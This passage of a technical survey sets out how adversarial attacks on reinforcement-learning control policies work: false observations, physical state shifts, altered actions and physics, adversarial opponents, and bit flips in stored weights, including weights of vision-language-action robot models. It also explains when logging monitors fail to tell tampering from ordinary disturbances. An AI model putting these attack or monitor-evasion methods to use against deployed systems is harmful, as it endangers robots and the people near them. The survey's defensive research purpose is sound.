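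The definition needs a larger change to cover randomised policies. Xiong and colleagues define a policy as a probability distribution over actions, but their rollout formula treats π(s) as a single action. This is harmless if the policy always takes the same action in the same state during the test. Otherwise, the same perturbed state can lead to the unsafe set U in one run and not in the next, so the definition has to use the probability of reaching U.

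Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps stays at or below a threshold from every allowed starting state. They calculate this probability backwards from the last step. A failure state has probability 1, even if it is the starting state, and a safe state with no steps left has probability 0. Any other state's probability is the average over its possible next states, with one fewer step left. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same probability to classify a starting state as safe if its probability of failure is below the threshold. An attack on a randomised policy could then be a perturbation that moves the state across the threshold.

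Suppose the example policy, when x is far from zero, tosses a fair coin at each step and pushes with a strength of either 0.06 or 0.10. x always falls from below 0.3 and always rises from above 0.5, but between those values the outcome depends on the coin. Over a long run, the system fails about 26% of the time from 0.38 and about 62% of the time from 0.41. If a start counts as unsafe when its chance of failure is above 50%, moving x from 0.38 to 0.41 is an attack. If the threshold is 5%, the same move is not an attack, because 0.38 was already unsafe. One safe rollout from 0.38 and one failure from 0.41 would prove little, because luck alone could produce that pair of results.

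Finally, the six conditions do not require that another policy could have avoided the failure from s′. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) includes this requirement in its definition of a *bug*. A failing state is a bug in the policy only if some other policy avoids the failure from the same state, so confirming a bug means finding such a policy. The paper looks for an easier way to confirm bugs, using optimistic estimates of what the best policy could achieve. It shows that these estimates do not help by themselves, because the tester still needs a policy that does better.

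*Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing trained policies, uses a method that needs no second policy. If a policy succeeds from a hard state but fails from an easier version of it, something is wrong with the policy. In the Cart Pole task, the testers made states easier by reducing the pole's angle and found more than 100 such bugs. The method depends on knowing which state is easier. A pole that leans left while swinging right is already returning to upright, so reducing its lean could make the task harder, and some of the 100 might not be faults. The method also misses consistent faults. The capped policy in the example has avoidable failures between 0.4 and 0.5, but the method misses them because the policy fails from every state above 0.4 and so never succeeds from a state harder than one it fails from.

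### Falsification over starting states and settings

Engineers were already searching for failures in simulation, which they call *falsification*, before anyone defined adversarial state attacks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes falsification as showing that some initial state leads to a trajectory that violates a specification. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) widened the search from initial states to any uncertain setting of the simulator in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*. They list the settings in w, give each a permitted range, and score the resulting trajectory much as Xiong and colleagues later did. Any w that scores below zero is a counterexample.

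In the Mountain Car task, a car has to climb out of a valley. Ghosh and colleagues varied the car's initial position and velocity, the goal's location, the maximum speed and the maximum engine power. For a two-dimensional robot arm, they varied the goal's position and added small shifts to the arm's initial position and velocity. Their search uses the scores of earlier simulations to choose the next settings to test. On the arm, the search consistently found counterexamples, while random testing found none in some of its ten attempts of 200 simulations each. For one of the two Mountain Car policies, the worst counterexample from their search scored −0.54 on average, compared with −0.04 for random testing.

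This kind of test has no safe reference rollout and no ε, so keeping failures realistic depends on the ranges. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a simulator's parameters are only estimates, so a policy that fails for values near the estimate could fail on the real system. They also argue that small local changes to a network's input, as in the attacks of Huang and colleagues on video-game policies, are often not meaningful for dynamic systems. The definition of Xiong and colleagues partly answers this objection because it judges a perturbation by whether the system later becomes unsafe. But wide ranges can be unrealistic too. Engine power in the Mountain Car test varies by a factor of five, which represents a different car rather than a small error in the simulator.

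Without a reference rollout, a counterexample shows that the policy fails under some setting, but not that a small change caused the failure. In the example, a search for the lowest score over all starting states from 0 to 1 would end at 1, where no policy could prevent failure. Limiting the search to the ε-neighbourhood of a safe rollout would instead lead to the narrow band just above 0.4, where a small change reverses the outcome. A falsification test restricted to the normal starts, from 0 to 0.38, would find no failures.

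Xiong and colleagues contrast their attacks, which may come at any step of a rollout, with the initial and goal states that Ghosh and colleagues varied. The contrast holds for the arm and for Mountain Car, but not for a third experiment in the 2018 paper. There, a car travelling at 3 metres per second has to stop before an obstacle 5 metres ahead, and w consists of 100 sensor readings of the obstacle's position, one for each step, each off by up to half a metre. The search found sequences of readings that make the car overshoot, by about 1.4 centimetres in the worst cases. Only the car's controller moves it, braking in response to false readings. Xiong and his three co-authors later studied false readings in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022), where the attacker aims to reduce reward.

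## Does the attacker move the system or only change what the policy sees?

In Xiong and colleagues' 2020 definition, the attacker moves the system, and the policy continues from the new state with correct readings. In most later work, the attacker changes only the readings that reach the policy, as a faulty sensor or a compromised perception system would. The first is a physical state perturbation and the second is an observation perturbation, but papers use "state perturbation" for both.

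*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* defines a state perturbation attack as one that changes only the observed state. *TCRL* (2026) also models an attack on the observation channel, although its description of the attacker perturbing "the true state returned by the environment" sounds physical. A survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), classifies false observations as attacks that perturb the state space. The safest way to tell which attack a paper means is to check its formula for the next state.

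An observation perturbation can have a physical cause. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong et al., 2017) mentions paint on a stop sign that confuses a self-driving car. The paint changes the policy's input but not the car's position, speed or brakes.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang and colleagues gave the observation attack its usual formal version, also in 2020. They start from a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ. To this they add an adversary ν (nu), a function that takes the true state s and returns a false one, and a set B(s) of false states that it may return. B(s) is usually a small neighbourhood of s, for instance everything within a sensor's error. Each step then runs as follows:

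1. The system is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a false state ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy draws an action a from π(· | ν(s)).
4. The environment draws the next state from p(· | s, a), using the true s.

Without randomness, and with s′ for the changed state, the two attacks differ in one place:

observation perturbation: s(t+1) = f(s, π(s′))

physical state perturbation: s(t+1) = f(s′, π(s′))

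The policy receives s′ in both cases, but only the physical attack moves the system to s′. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attack on observations with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and crashes into a wall.

Their adversary may falsify the reading at every step, and it always gives the same false reading for the same true state. Against a fixed policy, an adversary that picked its false readings at random could do no better. The worst that it can do satisfies the equation

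V(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of E[R + γ V(s(t+1))]

where the policy draws its action from π(· | s′) and the system moves on from s. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any initial guess for V, converges to the solution. The false reading s′ enters the equation only through the action that it produces, so a reading that leaves the action unchanged gains the attacker nothing.

Finding a good policy under such attacks is harder than finding the strongest attack on a fixed policy. Zhang and colleagues build a three-state toy example in which the attacker reports state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1. The policy that is best without an attack then gets no reward, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still gets some. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any randomised one, but this may not be true under attack.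 There may also be no policy that is best from every state at once.

These results concern policies that react only to the current reading. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that a policy that also uses past readings may earn more reward than any memoryless one, because it can detect patterns in what the attacker sends.

Two older models cover physical changes to the system. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the policy receives the true state, but the transition probabilities are the worst ones in a permitted set. Zhang and colleagues consider this model better suited to changes in quantities such as mass or length. In a two-player Markov game, both players see the true state, and an opponent's actions help determine the next state. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) adds safety constraints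 to this kind of physical interference, such as a driver who refuses to yield. It points out that the opponent's action that reduces reward the most need not be the one that harms safety the most.

### Misreading a state is not being in it

Liu and colleagues write the expected safety cost after a single false reading at state s as

Ṽ(s) = E[c + γ V(s(t+1))]

The policy chooses its action from the perturbed reading ν(s), but the system moves on from its true state s. V is the expected cost with correct readings from then on. Ṽ(s) is not the same as V(ν(s)), the expected cost of actually being at ν(s), because the next state still follows from s.

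In the example system, whether the attacker moves the state or only changes what the policy sees can determine whether the system stays safe or fails. If x is actually 0.42, the capped policy fails. If x is 0.38 and the policy misreads it as 0.42, it pushes down with 0.08, as it would have done with the correct reading, so the misreading has no effect.

Liu and colleagues also limit how much harm one false reading can do:

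Ṽ(s) − V(s) ≤ 2Lε (p + γ/(1 − γ)) C

C is the largest cost of a single step and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state from s in one step. L measures how fast the policy's action probabilities change as its input changes. If the policy gives the same action for every reading within ε, L is zero and a false reading within that range cannot cause harm. There is no comparable guarantee for physical perturbations, because a policy can take the same action at two neighbouring states and still reach safety from one and failure from the other, as happens on either side of 0.4.

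The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes the same contrast in terms of time. A false reading affects the rest of a trajectory only if it changes the policy's decision at that step, whereas a change to the dynamics at a single step affects the whole future. Such a change need not do damage, though. Near zero, where the example policy is below its cap, a physical displacement soon disappears.

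### Neither attack contains the other

In the example system, each attack can succeed where the other fails. The physical attack is therefore not always the stronger one, even though it changes both the policy's input and the system's position.

Suppose the system starts at x = 0.38 and the attacker can change each reading by at most ε = 0.03. A false reading at step 0 then lies between 0.35 and 0.41, and the policy applies the same push for every reading above 0.08. False readings can therefore weaken the push only once x has fallen below 0.11. Even if the attacker falsifies every reading, the attack can at most hold x about 0.04 from zero, so no false readings within this limit cause a failure. Physically shifting the system by 0.03, to x = 0.41, does cause one.

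If x starts at 0.38, an attacker using one false reading must report a value below 0.056 to make the policy push too weakly to keep x under 0.4. This requires an ε above 0.324, about 16 times the 0.02 needed to cause the failure by physically shifting x.

The policy now has a fault that makes it push upward with 0.1 for readings from 0.19 to 0.21. For all other readings it behaves as before. The system starts at x = 0.18, with ε = 0.12. Without an attack, x goes through 0.180, 0.136, 0.083 and 0.020, so the readings never enter the faulty range.

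A single physical shift can move x to at most 0.30. From there x drifts down and may land in the faulty range, where the worst case is 0.21. The policy then pushes x to 1.2 × 0.21 + 0.1 = 0.352. Since 0.352 is below 0.4, x drifts down again, and it never exceeds 0.352 no matter how often this repeats.

An attacker who falsifies readings can report 0.20 at step 0 and again at step 1:

1.2 × 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.316

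1.2 × 0.316 + 0.1 = 0.479

The second false reading differs from the true value by 0.116, so it is still within the budget. From 0.479 the policy can't bring x back even with correct readings, and x passes 1 at step 14. (A policy that used the actuator's full strength at once could still save it, since 0.479 is below 0.5.)

This comparison is not quite fair because it allows two false readings but only one physical shift. With two shifts, the physical attacker also succeeds. Shifting x from 0.18 to 0.21 triggers the fault, the policy then pushes x to 0.352, and a second shift of 0.12 moves it to 0.472.

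A start at 0.27 removes the objection. The rollout without an attack passes through 0.244, 0.213 and 0.175 and just misses the faulty range. With the same ε of 0.12, one physical shift reaches at most 0.39, from which x comes down. One false reading of 0.20 takes x to 0.424, and failure follows. The next value of x depends on both where the system is and what the policy reads:

| | Policy reads 0.27 | Policy reads 0.20 |
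|---|---|---|
| x really is 0.27 | 0.244 (no attack) | 0.424 (observation perturbation) |
| x really is 0.20 | 0.160 (shift after the decision) | 0.340 (physical state perturbation) |

Only the misreading crosses 0.4. The 2024 survey calls the remaining combination, in the lower left, *current state perturbation*. The attacker moves the system after the policy has chosen its action but before the action takes effect, so the policy acts on a reading that was correct a moment earlier. Xiong and colleagues' 2020 definition corresponds to the survey's *next state perturbation*, in which the policy receives the changed state before it decides.

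The false reading succeeds because the budget limits the change in the reading, not the resulting change in the action. Misreading 0.27 as 0.20 changes the input by 0.07 but changes the action from −0.08 to +0.1, a difference of 0.18. The next state also changes by 0.18, so the misreading has the same effect as physically moving the system by 0.18 one step later, which is 1.5 times the budget.

For the policy without the fault, however, the physical attack can do everything the observation attack can. That policy's action never changes by more than its reading does, so a physical shift within ε, one step later, can reproduce the effect of any false reading within ε. In general, whether this holds depends on how steeply the policy's action changes with its input and how strongly the action moves the system. Neural networks can be steep in places, as Huang and colleagues showed with their attacks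 on Atari policies.

### A direct comparison on a simulated motorway

Few experiments have applied the two kinds of perturbation to the same policy. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021) did so in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. They computed a small change to the car's observation, which lists the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. They then either passed the changed observation to the policy or moved the simulated vehicles to match it. At equal ε, moving the vehicles reduced the car's performance more. Schott and colleagues explain that a false observation changes future states only indirectly, through the policy's behaviour.

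They also tried computing the change in two ways, by targeting either the network that chooses actions or the critic, a network that estimates future reward. Attacks on the action network worked better for false observations, and attacks on the critic worked better for moved vehicles. This fits the formulas above. Lowering the critic's estimate creates a situation that really is bad if the vehicles move, but if only the observation changes, the policy sees a danger that isn't there and may respond by driving cautiously.

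The result is limited because the experiment measured task performance rather than entry into an unsafe set, although a collision does end the episode. The comparison was also possible only because each number in the observation corresponds to a quantity in the simulator. There may be no arrangement of real vehicles that would produce a camera image with slightly altered pixels.

The two attacks can at first be indistinguishable to the policy. A policy with a memory might predict that x will be 0.376 and receive a reading of 0.41. It should rely on that reading if a gust has moved the system, but disregard it if the sensor is faulty. A defence proposed by Xiong and colleagues in 2022 replaces readings that look anomalous with estimates of the true values, which suits a faulty sensor but could discard a correct reading after a real gust.

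### One perturbation or many

The formal definitions also differ in how often the attacker may act, which can matter as much as ε. When the example system starts at 0.38, a physical attacker who can shift the state repeatedly needs shifts only about a sixth as large as one who can shift it once. From the same start, repetition barely helps an attacker who falsifies readings. A single false reading needs an ε above 0.324, and false readings at every step still need more than 0.32. While x is near 0.38, a reading that is wrong by less than 0.30 leaves the push at its cap, so repeating the error has no effect that could accumulate.

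Lin and colleagues limit the number of steps at which the attacker can change an observation. Their attacker replaces each observation s(t) with s(t) + b(t)δ(t), where b(t) is 1 at the steps under attack and 0 elsewhere, and the sum of all b(t) may not exceed a limit Γ. Without that limit, an episode of L steps has 2^L possible choices of when to attack. They argue that an attacker who changes every observation is easier to detect. On five Atari games, their attack reduced the score as much as one that perturbed every frame, with a quarter as many perturbations.

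Lin and colleagues also described an attack that steers the policy to a state the attacker chooses. The attacker plans a series of actions, then has to falsify each reading so that the policy takes the next action in the plan. They report a success rate above 70%.

In some tasks, the attacker needs far fewer perturbations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that one false observation was enough in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and two were enough in the Atari games Pong and Breakout. When planning the attack, they assume that a false observation can make the policy take any action the attacker wants. That would be wrong for the capped policy at 0.38 with ε = 0.03, because every permitted reading produces the same action.

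Xiong and colleagues adopted a similar scheme for observation attacks in 2022. The false observation must lie within ε of the true one, and an indicator function determines from the current observation whether to attack. Unlike their 2020 attacker, this one can attack again whenever the indicator marks an observation as vulnerable. Under attack, the robots lose reward and fall down.

Wu and colleagues keep the unsafe set U in their definition. The true state s produces an observation o = f(s), such as a camera image, where f is the sensor, not the dynamics. The attacker chooses a sequence of perturbations δ(0), …, δ(T−1), each of size at most ε, and the policy receives o(t) + δ(t). The attack succeeds if any resulting true state is in U. Of the observation attacks described here, this one is closest to the 2020 physical definition, since success in both depends on whether the true state becomes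 unsafe.

Attacks that repeatedly perturb observations are still common in work on safety limits. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) adds a bounded change to the observation at each control step while the robot's physical state evolves normally. *TCRL* also perturbs every observation, but couples the perturbations across time steps.

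A limit of ε at each step lets the total perturbation grow with the length of the run. Over 100 steps, perturbations of 0.03 each add up to an L2 norm of 0.3. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead applies one norm limit to the whole sequence, so a large perturbation at one step leaves less for the others. The choice of norm then affects which attacks stay within the limit. In the attack from 0.18, the two false readings of 0.20 are wrong by 0.02 and 0.116. The L2 norm of these errors is 0.118, within a total limit of 0.12, but their L1 norm is 0.136, which exceeds it. Under L1 the attacker would have to choose readings closer to the true values, such as 0.19 and 0.21, whose errors sum to 0.116.

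Liu and colleagues give one bound for a single false reading and a much weaker one for false readings throughout an episode. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the largest cost per step is 1, and a false reading changes the policy's action probabilities by at most one percentage point. One false reading can raise the expected cost by no more than 2. For false readings at every step, the bound on the cost is more than 980. The discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out at these values. Liu and colleagues call it tight because the permitted increase vanishes as ε or L goes to zero, but that is little evidence of its accuracy for perturbations of a realistic size.

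The main definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | What the attacker changes | How often | What counts as success | Physical cause it models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 2020 | True state | Once, at any step | The rollout enters the unsafe set | Bump in the ground, mild turbulence |
| *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* | How the true state evolves | Throughout the run | Lower reward or a violated safety constraint | Another driver who refuses to yield |
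| Lin and colleagues | Policy's input | At most Γ chosen steps | Lower reward; in the steering attack, arrival at a chosen state | Paint on a stop sign |
| Zhang and colleagues | Policy's input | Every step | Lower total reward | GPS error and other measurement error |
| Liu and colleagues | Policy's input | Every step; one step in a separate bound | Higher expected safety cost | Sensor noise, errors in upstream perception |
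| Wu and colleagues | Policy's input | Every step | The true state enters the unsafe set | Altered camera images or lidar data |
| Xiong and colleagues, 2022 | Policy's input | Steps that an indicator marks as vulnerable | Lower total reward | Sensor error, weather |

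## How does this differ from attacks on actions or parameters?

Shifted states and false readings leave the actuators, the physics and the policy's weights alone. An attacker who can alter any of these can also make a policy fail from a state where it would otherwise have stayed safe. With all its parts shown, one pass through the loop is

o(t) = g(s(t))

a(t) = π_θ(o(t))

s(t+1) = f_μ(s(t), a(t))

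Here g is the sensor, θ (theta) denotes the policy's parameters, such as its network weights, and μ (mu) denotes physical constants, such as mass and friction. An attacker can replace s, o, a, μ or θ. An opponent who shares the environment adds another input to f.

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) let the attacker intervene whenever information passes between the policy and the environment within a time step. The attacker can change the state, the observation, the action and the reward. A false reward has no effect on a policy whose parameters are fixed, because the policy no longer learns from rewards. False rewards matter during training, where such interference is called poisoning and is a separate problem.

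| What the attacker changes | Access needed | What stays intact | How long it lasts | What a monitor could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | A way to push or move the system | Sensors, policy, physics | One moment, though the system continues from the new state | A jump that the last command does not explain |
| Observation | The sensor or its link to the policy | True state, policy, physics | One step or many | Readings that disagree with a prediction or a second sensor |
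| Action | The actuator or its link to the policy | Readings, policy, physics | One step or many | An actuator output that differs from the command |
| Environment parameters | The machine or its surroundings, for instance to add a load | Readings, policy, actuators | Usually the whole run | Small prediction errors that recur |
| An opponent's behaviour | Control of another agent nearby | Every part of the policy's own loop | The whole run | Odd behaviour by the opponent |
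| Policy parameters | The memory or file that holds the weights | Sensors, actuators, physics | Until someone reloads the weights | Stored weights that no longer match the original |

### Three failures from an untouched start

The example policy normally brings x down from 0.38, since the boundary between recovery and failure is at 0.4. Each of three small changes elsewhere in the loop makes the same run fail, with x and its reading left alone at the start:

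| Change | Effect | x first exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.03 to the first action | The push is −0.05 instead of −0.08, so x goes to 0.406 | Step 27 |
| Raise the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.22 | The boundary moves to 0.08/0.22 = 0.364 | Step 19 |
| Lower the policy's cap from 0.08 to 0.075 | The boundary moves to 0.075/0.2 = 0.375 | Step 27 |

The altered action pushes x across a fixed boundary. Changing the growth factor or the cap instead moves the boundary below x, and the change has to last. Raising the growth factor for a single step adds only 0.0076 to x, which then falls as before. x takes five steps to pass 0.4 with the higher factor and nine with the lower cap.

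Suppose a monitor logs every reading and command, and predicts the next reading from the original physics. After the altered action, the predicted reading is 0.376 and the actual reading is 0.406. A gust that shifts x by 0.03 just before step 1 would produce the same log. The monitor therefore cannot distinguish a hijacked actuator from a gust unless the actuator also reports the force it applied. With the higher growth factor, the prediction is off by 0.0076 at the first step and by 2% of x at every later step, which a monitor with an imprecise model could miss.

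The lower cap causes no prediction error, because the system responds to the weaker command as the physics predicts. To detect it, the monitor would have to compare the command with what the original policy would have commanded, or check the stored parameters directly.

### Which attacks can reproduce which

An attacker who falsifies a reading can obtain only actions that the policy already outputs for inputs within ε. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, turn this into a definition. Let h be a rule that replaces each state s with a false one h(s) within ε of it. The policies that the attacker can bring about are

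B(π) = { π_h : π_h(· | s) = π(· | h(s)) for every s }

and attacking means picking the worst member of this set. In the example, with ε = 0.03, every policy in the set behaves like the original whenever x is above 0.11. The altered action of −0.05 is one that the policy would choose only on reading 0.05, so no permitted false reading at 0.38 can reproduce it. In the same 2021 paper, Sun and colleagues warn that a policy hardened against false readings may still fail against an attacker who alters actions.

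A false reading is therefore a restricted action attack, provided that the action attacker may choose any action. This can fail to hold when both attacks have the same numerical limit. When the faulty policy in the previous section received a reading of 0.20 instead of 0.27, its action changed by 0.18, which took x to 0.424. An attacker who may change one action by at most 0.12 can only bring x to 0.364, after which x falls again.

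An altered action has the same effect as a physical shift of the state one step later, so an attacker with a large enough budget for shifting the state could move the system directly to wherever the altered action would take it. An attacker who alters actions can only reproduce shifts that the actuators can produce. From 0.38, x moves to 0.376 without an attack, and the actuator's full range can take it anywhere from 0.356 to 0.556. Altering the action can therefore reproduce an upward shift of up to 0.18 but a downward shift of only 0.02. It can't reproduce a shift of the starting state, because no action comes before it.

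Actions can reproduce far fewer state shifts when there are more state variables. The four-legged robot that Xiong and colleagues tested has 29 state variables but only 8 motor commands. The states it can reach in one step from a given state therefore form at most an eight-dimensional surface in a 29-dimensional space, so almost all small shifts lead to a state off that surface.

### Altered actions and altered physics

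*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two kinds of interference with actions, both governed by a number α between 0 and 1. In the *probabilistic* version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α. In the *noisy* version, the system always receives a blend of the two actions, (1 − α) times the policy's plus α times the adversary's. The paper compares replacement to a sudden push and blending to a steady force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected.

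The same α can produce quite different risks under blending and replacement. Suppose α = 0.1, the value in their main experiments, and the adversary in the example always chooses +0.1. Blending weakens the push from 0.08 to 0.062 and moves the boundary to 0.31, so the run from 0.38 is certain to fail. Under replacement, the run fails if the adversary's action replaces the policy's at any of the first twelve steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If this happens at the first step, x goes to 0.556, from which no policy can recover.

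The two versions also need different defences. Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal under replacement, while the best policy under blending may have to be randomised.

Tessler and colleagues also prove that replacement is a special case of the robust Markov decision process described earlier. The permitted transition probabilities are mixtures, with weight 1 − α on the normal dynamics and α on what the adversary's action would cause. The designer therefore doesn't need to specify a set of possible physics, which they consider a practical obstacle to using robust Markov decision processes. They acknowledge that a single number, α, cannot represent every worst case. Their set also lets the worst case differ from state to state. This is reasonable for pushes but not for extra mass, which stays the same throughout a run.

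*Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) uses separate terms for changes to physical parameters such as mass and friction, direct shifts of the state, and errors in the observation. Parameters could take any value from half to one and a half times the normal one, with a new value drawn at each step. Few real causes would make a robot's mass vary from one moment to the next, so this models uncertainty about the physics better than it models tampering.

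The range is also wide. Applied to the growth factor in the example, it would allow values up to 1.8, at which the capped policy fails from any x above 0.1 and even the best policy fails above 0.125. Yet raising the factor by less than 1% is enough to make the run from 0.38 fail. Based on an analysis of linear systems, Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that a controller is this sensitive when it needs nearly all its force to keep a system stable, because it has little left to compensate for errors in the model. The capped policy needs nearly all its force for most of its run from 0.38.

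### An opponent in the same environment

An attacker with no access to the policy's sensors, actuators or memory may still act in the same environment, such as a road or a playing field. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this case in simulated contests between two robots. They held the victim's policy fixed and trained an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The opponent had no access to the internals of the victim's network and trained for less than 3% as many steps as the victim.

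In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner's policy responded with poor actions. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to defeat the runner.

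Gleave and colleagues tested whether the blocker was physically obstructing the runner by hiding the blocker's position from the runner, fixing that part of its observation at a typical value. The runner then won 99% of the time against the same adversary. The harm therefore came through what the runner observed, as in an observation perturbation, even though every reading had been correct and a check for faulty sensors would have found nothing wrong. Hiding the blocker is a poor general remedy, because it raised the runner's loss rate against a normal blocker from 47% to 78%.

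This threat has no perturbation bound ε. The opponent can do anything its body and the rules allow, and the resulting observations may be very different from the usual ones. The rules can still limit the attack tightly. In a sumo contest, the adversary would lose if it fell, so it knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won less often than normal opponents did.

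### Tampering with stored weights

Changing the policy's parameters requires access to the memory or file that holds them. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) lists several routes, including malicious software that finds and edits the parameter file, and voltage changes that corrupt particular bits. It also lists Rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, where it has no permission to write.

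In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied bit flips to large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Their attacker knows the weights and has a few sample observations, but cannot change the inputs or the environment. The attacker estimates how much each possible flip would push the robot's actions in a chosen direction and picks those with the largest estimated effect.

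On one set of simulated tasks, three selected flips reduced a policy's success rate from 88% to zero in 50 trials, while 300 random flips left it at 80%. Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to modest errors that compound over about 200 steps. However, the errors averaged 0.105 per step, about 60% of the typical action size reported for that policy, which is fairly large. Policies that build each action through a series of small refinements needed 100 to 300 flips.

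In a test on a real robot arm, which had to place a block in a bowl, the arm failed all 20 trials with 100 selected flips in its weights. It had succeeded 14 times with its original weights and 16 times with 100 random flips. The experimenters wrote the altered values directly into the weights, so the test shows what such flips would do, but not that an attacker could cause 100 chosen flips in a working robot. The test also measured task completion rather than safety.

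In the example, the effect of an attack depends on which bit it flips. Suppose the policy stores its cap in thousandths as an eight-bit number, so that 0.08 becomes 80, or 01010000. Flipping the bit worth 16 leaves 64, which lowers the cap to 0.064 and the boundary to 0.32. Flipping the bit worth 64 leaves 16, which lowers the cap to 0.016 and the boundary to 0.08. Either flip makes the run from 0.38 fail. Flipping any of the other six bits raises the cap, which makes the policy safer, at least up to the actuator's own limit of 0.1.

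The natural budget for this attack is the number of bits flipped, and *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack as a list of the bits to flip. This budget does not specify how far the policy's behaviour may change. In the example, one flip can change the stored cap by as little as 0.001 or as much as 0.128.

### Are they all one disturbance?

All these attacks can be written as a single disturbance d added to the loop. For the example,

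x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + π(x(t)) + d(t)

Altering the action corresponds to d = 0.03 at step 0 and d = 0 afterwards. Raising the growth factor corresponds to d = 0.02 x(t) at every step. Lowering the cap corresponds to d = 0.005 for as long as the policy pushes at its limit. A false reading that is off by up to 0.03 when the state is 0.38 gives d = 0.

McMahan and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, the best attack through any combination of state, observation, action and reward can be found by solving one enlarged Markov decision process with standard methods. Sun and colleagues likewise treat attacks on readings and attacks on actions as two ways of replacing one policy with another. An engineer can therefore use a single method to search for the worst disturbance, whatever its source.

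The budgets are not interchangeable, even though the attacks share an equation. Raising the growth factor by 0.02 has the same effect as a push of 0.0076 when x is 0.38, but only 0.002 when x is 0.1. A limit of 0.03 on state shifts therefore cannot be converted into a fixed limit on changes to the growth factor, let alone on flipped bits. The equation also does not account for the access each attack requires. To reproduce the effect of the lower cap, an attacker who controls the actuator would have to interfere at every step, whereas one who can write to memory needs to change a stored number only once.

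McMahan and colleagues compared three kinds of attack on one policy, which walks across a grid towards a goal and loses points for entering lava. The policy scores 3 without interference. The best attack on its readings lowered the score to −100, and the best attack on its actions lowered it to −160. The best attack on its true position lowered it only to 0, even though the attacker could move the policy anywhere in the permitted region. A policy that reads its position correctly and controls its own steps walks straight out of the lava, but under either of the other attacks it goes back in. This ranking depends on the scoring, since a single entry would count as failure if lava were defined as an unsafe set.

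Defences differ even more than attacks. McMahan and colleagues prove that when the attacker can falsify readings, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for the worst cases. If the policy always sees the true state and the horizon is finite, an optimal defence against the remaining attacks can be computed in polynomial time. The difference arises because a policy that receives false readings has to choose actions without knowing which state it is in.

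Training a policy against one threat may not protect it against another. When Tessler and colleagues trained policies against altered actions, the policies coped better than ordinary ones with changed physics in most of their simulated tasks, but on the inverted pendulum the policy trained against replaced actions did worse. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also tested training against replaced actions and found that the resulting policies lacked robustness, though that paper was promoting a rival method. Gleave and colleagues trained a victim policy further against an adversarial opponent, which protected it from that opponent. Repeating the attack then produced a new opponent that beat the victim, this time by physically blocking it.

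Some defences cover several threats. In the example, a backup policy that pushes with the actuator's full strength of 0.1 rescues the run after the altered action and under the higher growth factor, where the backup's boundary is 0.455. It also rescues the run with the lowered cap if its own parameters are intact. But if an attacker adds 0.03 to every action, including the backup's, only 0.07 of the push remains, so the boundary falls to 0.35 and the run from 0.38 fails.

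One defense specific to tampered weights is to compare them with a trusted copy or a checksum and reload them if they differ. Gao and colleagues estimate that even simple error-checking data for a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory. Protecting only the most sensitive 3.1% of one policy's weights kept its success rate at 60% after 100 bit flips chosen from the unprotected weights, but a similar approach failed on a policy that refines its actions step by step.

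Monitoring a network's outputs does not replace reloading its weights after an attack. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), a monitor flagged more than 96% of inputs after an attack but could not restore the correct outputs. A walking robot with such a monitor would still need a usable command at the next step.

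## How are such perturbations found, and when do they work best?

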